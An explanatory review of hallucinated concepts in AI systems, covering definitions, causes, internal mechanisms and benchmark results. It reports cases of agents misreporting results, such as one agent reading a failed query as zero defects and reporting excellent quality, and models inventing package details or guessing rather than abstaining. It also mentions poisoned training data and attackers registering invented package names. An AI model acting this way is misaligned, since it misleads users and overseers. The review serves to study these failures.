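# Hallucinated Concepts as a Source of Wrong Decisions in AI Systems

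## What is a hallucinated concept, and when does it matter for a decision?

A hallucinated concept is something that does not exist but that an artificial intelligence (AI) model names, describes or treats as real. It may be a drug, a software package, a court case or an object in a picture. Suppose a hospital uses a model to condense long patient files into one page. One patient's page lists three medicines that she takes and a fourth, "Clutterine, 20 mg daily", that no company has ever made. An ordering program processes the page when a refill is due. Because Clutterine is not in the pharmacy's catalogue, the program orders the drug with the closest spelling, and the patient receives tablets that no doctor chose for her.

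Jung and Gonen (2026) coined the name Clutterine in *PhantomBench* by splicing real medical words. It is one of more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names they use to test language models. The hospital is made up too, but AI scribes, programs that write up consultations for doctors, are already used in England's National Health Service. The patients' body Healthwatch England found that they got drug names and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). Twenty-seven such products were in use at the time. A garbled drug name may be the name of another real drug or of no drug at all, and the two cases need different checks.

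### How a model writes

Generative models produce new text, code or pictures. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and hands the longer text back to the model, which computes the next set of probabilities. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the probabilities multiply:

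P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token follows the ones before it, not whether the thing exists. Once "Clutter" appears in a list of medicines, "-ine" is a likely ending because many drug names end that way, and a dose in milligrams is likely to follow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists this token-by-token procedure among the causes of hallucination. A developer can connect the model to a drug database, but that lookup is a separate step.

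### Hallucination and its neighbours

Cossio repeats the common definition of hallucination, "plausible yet nonfactual content", but researchers disagree considerably about what the word means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where it meant anything the source document did not support, even if true. Later authors extended it to false statements about the world in general and, most recently, to the actions of agents, which are systems in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools.

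These usages can conflict. Suppose a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who studies summaries would count that reply as a hallucination, while someone who tests general knowledge would not.

Their answer is to make the tester say in advance what counts as true. The tester names a reference world W (a document, a database, a web page), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. An output for the input x is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c that comes out false:

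T(x, c) = false, judged by W and P

T is the rule that labels each claim true, false or unknown. A concept is hallucinated when the false claim is "this thing exists".

The formalism makes clear that existence depends on where one looks. As far as anyone can tell, clutterine exists nowhere. Jung and Gonen kept only terms with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which is good evidence of nonexistence but not proof. Other things are missing only locally. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows a coding agent (an agent that writes and runs software) trying to import `env` from a module that offers only `Env`. Plenty of other software contains something called `env`.

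Something that a model made up can also come to exist later. Programmers install software packages by name from package registries, which are public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there under a name that nobody has taken, including one that a model made up.

Two other kinds of error are closely related. One is a false statement about a real thing. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a medical letter that falsely recorded her as having taken the drug. The other is the wrong use of a real thing, as when a legal agent searches for court decisions with a tool built to find statutes, or reads a case date of 2018 as 2008. Both of these legal examples come from *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents that classifies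 them as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues would exclude the wrong choice of tool if the agent understood its surroundings correctly but planned badly.

To tell a hallucinated concept from an ordinary bug in code, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing the things it relies on. A sorting routine with a boundary off by one passes this test, because the algorithm is real and the fix is small. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` fails, because that module does not exist and any repair would have to replace it.

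Hallucinated concepts are not always easy to tell from ordinary errors. When a model picks a real programming function that does not suit the job, Dasu and colleagues call it an ordinary error if the function could satisfy some reading of the request, and a hallucination if the model treats the function as doing something it does not do. The same difficulty arises with images. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates objects that are not in the image from wrong attributes of objects that are. It counts a cat that the model calls a dog as a wrong attribute, though one could equally say that the model reported a nonexistent dog.

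The distinction is still worth keeping because preventing the two errors takes different checks. An existence check, which looks up a name in an outside record before anyone uses it, would expose Clutterine at once. It would miss the mushrooms because they are real, and only a comparison with what the patient said would catch that error.

### Three routes into a system

In the simplest case, while doing another task, the model invents something nobody mentioned. With agents, the invented item is often small and technical. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, has separate labels for made-up values, such as identifiers, names and web addresses, and for nonexistent endpoints, the addresses where one program offers a service to another. Such items are easy to miss because they rarely appear in the answer a person reads.

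In acceptance, by contrast, the thing is already in the question. A false presupposition is an assumption, built into a question or other input, that a nonexistent thing exists. For example, "Who is the king of France now?" presupposes that France has a king (*What Makes a Good Query?*, 2026). Jung and Gonen tested models with some questions that leave existence open ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?") and others that presume it ("Where was 'X' discovered?"). A model should respond to either by denying that the thing exists or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know the thing. The models did so less reliably when the question presumed existence.

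Once a model accepts the name of something that does not exist, it tends to invent details about it. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 how to clean up user-submitted web text with the npm package `@secure-io/sanitize`, which does not exist. The model attributed the package to Microsoft, gave a command to install it and documented its options. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models in their study. They observe that the false attribution removes the reader's reason to check the registry, and the code would sit in the part of an application that cleans untrusted input.

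Many real cases involve both invention and acceptance. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click `submit-btn`. The model accepted the nonexistent button from the person's instruction and invented an identifier for it.

The remaining route is absorption, in which the model picks up the nonexistent thing from a source where somebody planted it or included it by mistake. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, describes two points at which this can happen. During training, developers gather so much text from the web that inaccurate and deliberately poisoned material gets in, and they cannot easily filter it out without losing much good data. During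 use, many systems fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. False material in those documents can lead the model to a false answer even when the material contradicts what the model learned in training.

Absorption is hard to classify under the older definitions of hallucination. Suppose the hospital saves the page that lists Clutterine, and next month a second model summarises the file again and copies the name. The new summary is faithful to its source but lists a drug that does not exist. Propagation is when an error passes from one step or component to the next in this way. As a result, a model can receive an earlier model's invention in what appears to be a genuine record.

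### From a chat to a chain of programs

Whether any of this does damage depends on what surrounds the model. Gipiškis and colleagues define terms for describing these surroundings, many of them taken from European law and international standards. A general-purpose AI model can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, even if they all fall within a single field. A biology model that solves chemical equations and writes treatment plans therefore qualifies. A general-purpose AI system is a system that includes at least one such model. Their example is ChatGPT, which combines a language model with a content filter. The hospital's summariser and ordering program would together be another.

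They define harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. The word "Clutterine" on the page and the ordering program's rule of taking the closest spelling are both risk sources. It took both to send the patient the wrong medicine, and the harm comes later, if she swallows the tablets.

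Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish isolated failures, where harm follows directly from a fault, from system failures, where harm arises from how components interact. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when several trading programs that were each working as intended contributed to a brief collapse of the stock market. The hospital case lies between the two, because the summariser made an error but the ordering program worked as designed.

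If a person asks a chatbot about Clutterine and reads a confident but false paragraph, nothing further happens unless they act on it, and they may well search for the name first and find nothing. An automated chain contains a downstream decision, which is a choice or action, by a program or a person, that uses the model's output as input. The invented name matters there only if a program or person looks it up, trusts it or acts on it.

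People make serious decisions based on what chatbots tell them, and many hallucinated actions only produce an error message. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it calls a chatbot's factual error "merely misleading" but says a hallucinated action can cause irreversible failure.

### Four outcomes

In a **visible failure**, the program looks for something that isn't there and stops or reports an error, so anyone watching can see that something is wrong. The agent may still lose time or fail the task. Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, and confirmed 9,595 calls that relied on missing files, modules and the like. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three more steps and 22,400 tokens to reach a working version of the same command. In 30.3% of the episodes they traced, it never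 retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

In a **silent substitution**, something real replaces the nonexistent thing and the chain continues. The pharmacy's closest spelling is one example. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a subtler one from the development of a Siemens factory analytics system that ran on simulated production data. A user asked for quality problems at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4. The agent, running Qwen3-32B, queried the database for station "BOND-1", which did not exist. The query returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean zero defects and reported that quality was excellent at the station, which had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

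This is a single anecdote from a simulated plant, but the mechanism is general. Many databases answer a question about a nonexistent thing with an empty result instead of an error, and that looks like good news. Models can also replace an impossible task with a different one without saying so, as Dasu and colleagues describe. The resulting code may compile and run, with the falsehood only in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) adds that agents often write a well-worded justification in their reasoning for a step that cannot work, which gives a human reviewer less reason to stop it.

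A **wrong action** is a real-world step that nobody would have taken had they known the thing did not exist. It often follows a silent substitution, as when the hospital's order goes out or a manager leaves the bonding station uninspected. It can also happen directly, as when an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented and a developer who runs the install command installs the attacker's code. The nonexistent thing can do harm even without a real stand-in. A doctor who sees Clutterine on the list might fear an interaction and withhold a medicine the patient needs.

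Sometimes a hallucinated concept has **no effect** on the result, for example when a pharmacist strikes the line out or no later step uses it. Shan and colleagues found at least one hallucinated call in 32.3% of the runs in which the agent solved its task. The detours in those runs still used extra time and tokens.

Because the outcomes differ so much, a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its unit. The rate is the share of units, such as answers, mentions or tasks, that contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen use answers as the unit. They ask a model questions about nonexistent things and calculate the share of responses that fail to abstain. Shan and colleagues found a hallucinated call in 43.9% of runs, but only about 8% of all calls were hallucinated. Both of their figures include only visible failures, because they found candidates by searching the logs for errors. That search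 would have missed a query like the one for BOND-1, which raised no error.

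## Why do models describe things that do not exist?

A language model learns what sentences about medicines look like, and a sentence about a nonexistent medicine can look exactly the same. But models can also answer "I don't know", and often do. Some researchers have used statistics to explain why models don't give that answer more often. Others have looked inside models for signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

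### Writing is harder than checking

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, then post-train the resulting base model to be a helpful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if the text contains none.

Their proof compares writing with checking. A model that writes gives every possible text a probability, so it can also serve as a checker that accepts likely texts and rejects unlikely ones. If the model is a poor checker, it must also make errors when it writes.

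Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p, and the model has learned an approximation to it, p̂. The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

To test the model as a checker, mix two kinds of text in equal parts: valid texts from p, and errors picked at random. The checker accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of texts that it misjudges err_iiv, for "is it valid". For any training distribution without errors, and any model at all:

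err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes texts that its checker accepts and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated when the predicted chance of rain matches how often it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, when there is a gap, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would improve the model's predictions.

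The factor of two comes from the equal mix. An error that the checker wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mix, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share. Valid texts that the checker wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. It gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, and errors must make up the rest.

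Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the training distribution covers the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, but the sample that the model learned from happened to miss 200 of them. The model has memorised the other 800. For each of the missing 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the checker's threshold is 1/364. That is just above 1/365, so the checker rejects all 200 true birthdays. They make up 20% of the valid half of the mix, or 10% of the whole. The checker makes no other mistakes, and δ is zero. With one right answer and 364 wrong ones per question, the bound is:

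2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

### Facts that appear only once

In practice, nobody knows how many facts a training set is missing, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate it. In a large sample, the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones.

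Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. Their singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. They assume that the facts are arbitrary, so that nobody could work out one from the others, and that each question has a single correct answer, though "I don't know" also counts as valid. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

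N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. If 20% of the examples are singletons, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound for birthdays is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples, the bound is about 7.7%. The paper leaves out these corrections in its summary, which is that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when 20% of the examples are singletons.

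The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the main step of the proof. The training data contain no information about the birthdays they omit, so one can imagine that those dates were chosen only after training ended, which means no training method could have prepared the model for them.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but without questions or abstentions. The newer bound includes abstentions and holds even when the training text is filled with honest examples of "I don't know", which might seem like a cure for hallucination.

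Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework treats only what the training documents contain as true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it was true. The 2025 proof partly avoids this problem because it lets the researcher define errors as false statements, but it still assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training text contains many, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

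Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other articles. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for making references up. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate, but the theorem doesn't explain it either. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may well matter more for invented court cases and papers than the singleton rate does.

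### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that it only partly succeeds because developers compare models by their scores on public tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average even when q is 1/365. Nine of the ten widely used tests they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave some, but its scale might still rank an abstention below an answer that contains a hallucination.

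The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then has the expected score:

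q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when q is greater than t.

| Target confidence t | Points lost for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score for a random birthday | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.97 | 0 |

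(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. That is a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score (Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26). At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had abstained on every question, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

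Stating the penalty is not enough to make current models cautious. The experiment shows which safeguards a scoring rule would favour, but nobody retrained a model under the new rule, so the idea that better tests would lead to fewer inventions is still a conjecture. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so ordinary tests are closer to real use.

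The argument applies only indirectly to things that do not exist. Its proof assumes that every question has a correct answer other than an abstention. For "Where was Clutterine discovered?", the correct answer is that there is no such drug, and a test could give a point for that. But on ordinary questions a specific answer scores better than an admission of ignorance, and this could lead models to describe nonexistent things if the habit of guessing carries over. A search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

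### Features for known and unknown names

Statistics can show that a model will make errors, but not what happens inside the model when it is given an unfamiliar name. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, which every layer of the network updates. Researchers treat certain directions in the space of these vectors as features. The further a vector extends in a feature's direction, the more active the feature is.

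In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that separate known names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break the list of numbers down into a few active features at a time. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

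In Google's Gemma 2, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The clearest features of this kind were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), so one wrong letter or word can be enough to activate it. Meta's Llama 3.1 had similar features.

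Ferrando and colleagues then altered the features while the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, answered questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and could even make it decline one about a famous basketball player. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write to this feature, the model declined much less often. Raising the known-name feature had a weaker effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

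The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Raising the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was well known. All these interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's own internal signal at that point, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The interventions show that the features can control whether the model abstains, but not that they always do.

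In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their own company, Anthropic. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. In a chat, it said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, allowing the model to answer.

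When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". However, activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

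### How a half-familiar name misfires

The default refusal can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

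In Karpathy's case, the model could name a real paper. When it has no real paper to name, the same misfire would presumably lead it to make up a title.

Part of a name can also lead a model to the wrong person. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt whose correct answer was Elon Ganor. The details in the prompt, such as technology entrepreneur and founder of several companies, often appear in training text alongside a more famous Elon. The paper found that these associations came to dominate as the prompt passed through the layers, and the model strongly favoured Elon Musk. In a chain of programs, a lookup of the name would not catch the substitution, because Musk exists.

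### Revisions from 2026

Newer studies confirm that models carry a signal of familiarity, but they complicate the idea of a default refusal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on real and invented Polish people and places. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier reading the internal state just before the answer began scored a random real name above a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Some of this may come from how natural a name looks, since a classifier given only the letters did so 79% of the time.

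Of these four models, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The other three, from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, carried the signal but gave 1,600 answers each without declining. Even Gemma declined inconsistently. It did so between 52% and 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities.

Brzezinka also shifted Gemma's internal state along a "familiarity" direction. A shift towards the unfamiliar raised the share of well-known athletes Gemma declined to discuss from 24% to 100%. A shift the other way lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up their biographies. Random shifts of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly wrecked the text. The test covered only 42 athletes per group, and the direction came from the same athletes, so the effect may be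 smaller for other names.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the moment of decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A model gives every possible next token a score, z. They took the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer, c*, and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention, a*, and subtracted:

Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

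If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering the question x. The sign of Δ matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that something was wrong. But Δ was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average.

Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that push towards an answer tend to be in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstention mostly act in the last fifth of the network, often too late to reverse the decision. Amplifying the late components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer (from 29.6% to 19.7%), but increased the share of answerable questions that they declined (from 32.0% to 41.5%). Even extreme amplification did not eliminate the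 unfounded answers.

This is nearly the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found. In their account, the model declines to answer unless the name is familiar, while here it moves towards an answer unless a late correction stops it. Both may be right, since the studies used different models and questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, not invented names. Brzezinka's silent families suggest that refusing by default depends on how developers train a model and does not come with the ability to recognise names.

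### How parts become names

Invented concepts can sound plausible because they follow patterns that models have learned. Kalai and colleagues distinguish regular patterns, such as spelling, which models learn well, from arbitrary facts, which they often get wrong. Drug names follow a pattern, but which of the possible names belong to a drug is close to an arbitrary fact.

Suppose every drug name combined one of ten beginnings with one of ten endings, all equally common, and 30 of the 100 combinations were real. A model that had learned the parts but not which ones go together would produce a nonexistent drug 70% of the time, and every invented name would look right. Real models do much better because they learn many of the pairings, but they are weakest on the rare ones.

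Letter patterns alone are enough to generate names. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used made-up words that keep the letter-pair frequencies of real ones, including a city called Norminsk and a medicine called Alumil.

Models recombine words into longer names in the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". Kalai wrote no dissertation with any of these titles, though the words all suit the field and two of the titles share several words with the real one.

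Codes are an even clearer example, because their digits tell a reader very little. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) covers models that match phrases in medical text to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. All the models invented codes for mostly the same phrases, but they invented different codes. At least half of the 100 worst phrases did have a code in the answer key, so the models were often right that a code existed. This is what one would expect if they had learned the format of a code and which phrases need one, but not the code itself.

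### Questions that presume existence

Jung and Gonen found that models abstained less reliably when a question took a thing's existence for granted. One likely reason is that people seldom ask where something was discovered unless it exists, so in ordinary text the question is usually followed by a place. Lindsey and colleagues saw a pull towards the expected kind of answer in the question about Michael Batkin, where the mention of sport activated features that pushed the model towards naming a sport, and the "can't answer" features had to outweigh them. The question "Does Clutterine exist?" doesn't push a model towards a particular kind of detail in this way.

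Asking a model directly whether it knows something does not reliably prevent hallucination. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know.

This explanation combines separate findings. None of these experiments on models' internals tested it directly, which would require varying only how strongly the question presumed existence. People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this "semantic illusion" in 1981, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the term to language models.

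The text around a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question's wording. Dies and colleagues showed 21 models 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked whether a real fact was true. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements about famous fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. Unfamiliar inventions in a document can therefore make a model doubt facts about real things.

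## How often do models treat a nonexistent thing as real?

Models treat nonexistent things as real anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the question. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models with their benchmark PhantomBench, the most direct large test so far of how models respond to things that do not exist. For example, they asked models when invented festivals, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, took place. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B treated the festival as real in 0.2% of its answers, and Google's Gemma 3 12B did so in 97%. Both are fairly small models that anyone can download.

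### Making 62,411 things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen started with real names from 17 sources, including medical datasets, Wikipedia's science glossaries, a list of English legal terms and a database of events. To make a new term, their software cuts real words at common prefixes or suffixes and joins the start of one to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with invented words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To name an entity, their term for an event, place or creative work, it attaches a rare phrase to a common pattern. For example, it joins "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" to name a conference Methods in Intelligent Human.

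This gave them 109,573 candidates. To remove any that already existed, they searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at all. After thinning out overused name patterns, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

Dolma stops in 2023 and is incomplete, so two further checks were run on a sample of 2,260 names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Google Search, flagged 4.6% of them as existing. In the other check, 6.9%, possibly including some of the same names, appeared in Dolma in a slightly different form. Removing either group changed no hallucination rate by more than its margin of error. The averages are therefore fairly reliable, although any single name on the list might be real.

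It is less clear how convincing the invented names are. Two fluent English speakers rated 110 of them alongside 22 rare real ones. They found the invented entities less specific than the real ones, and they hardly agreed on whether a term looked well formed. Names that looked more plausible fooled models more often, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). A name that a model makes up itself follows patterns the model has learned, so it may be harder to catch than "Methods in Intelligent Human".

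### Grading the answers

Any specific information about a nonexistent thing is false, so Jung and Gonen need no answer key. They only have to decide whether each answer abstains. The hallucination rate is

HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

where N is the number of answers, rᵢ is the i-th answer, and the bracket counts 1 if that answer fails to abstain and 0 if it abstains.

There were too many answers to grade by hand, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them. To check its grading, the researchers had four people, one of them an author of the study, label 120 answers. They then left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and Gemini each agreed with the other three. Gemini did as well as each of the four people by this test, though the test gives it a small allowance for being cheaper than a human. Gemini was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers, and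 120 examples are too few to rule out some bias in its own favour.

The judge's instructions define abstention broadly. A model abstains if it expresses uncertainty, asks for context, points out a problem with the question or answers a corrected version of it. The researchers later sorted abstentions into types, one of which would count as acceptance under a stricter definition. Answers of this type decline to give the detail but still assume that the thing exists, for example by explaining that it has no particular date.

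Abstaining answers can also contain invented information. Asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no such event, then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers closely and found false or invented information in 11 of them (17%), all of which had counted as successes.

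Silent substitution is even harder to score. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real, without mentioning the switch. The description could be accurate, and a reader would probably never notice that it answers a different question. Jung and Gonen found no reliable way to count these cases.

### Whether it exists and what it means

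Across the full benchmark, the six models that Jung and Gonen tested most thoroughly failed to abstain in 16.2% of answers about whether a thing exists and 33.4% of answers about what it means. Averaging their published results for the other two basic questions gives 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places. The six are all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larger and newer models did not do clearly better on a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

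| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it appear? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepts an invented term as real when asked directly, but it describes the term's meaning in about four answers out of ten. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on seven of the eight combinations of question and concept type.

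A question that presumes a thing exists is usually more likely to produce a hallucination than one that leaves its existence open, but this can't be the whole explanation. "Where was it discovered?" presumes existence at least as firmly as "What does it mean?", yet most models in the table did better on the question about discovery. Qwen 3 8B even did slightly better on dates and places than on whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about a date or place allow fewer possible answers than questions about meaning. Their questions about a term's etymology, uses and relation to other ideas are also open-ended, and they too produced more hallucinations than those about dates and places.

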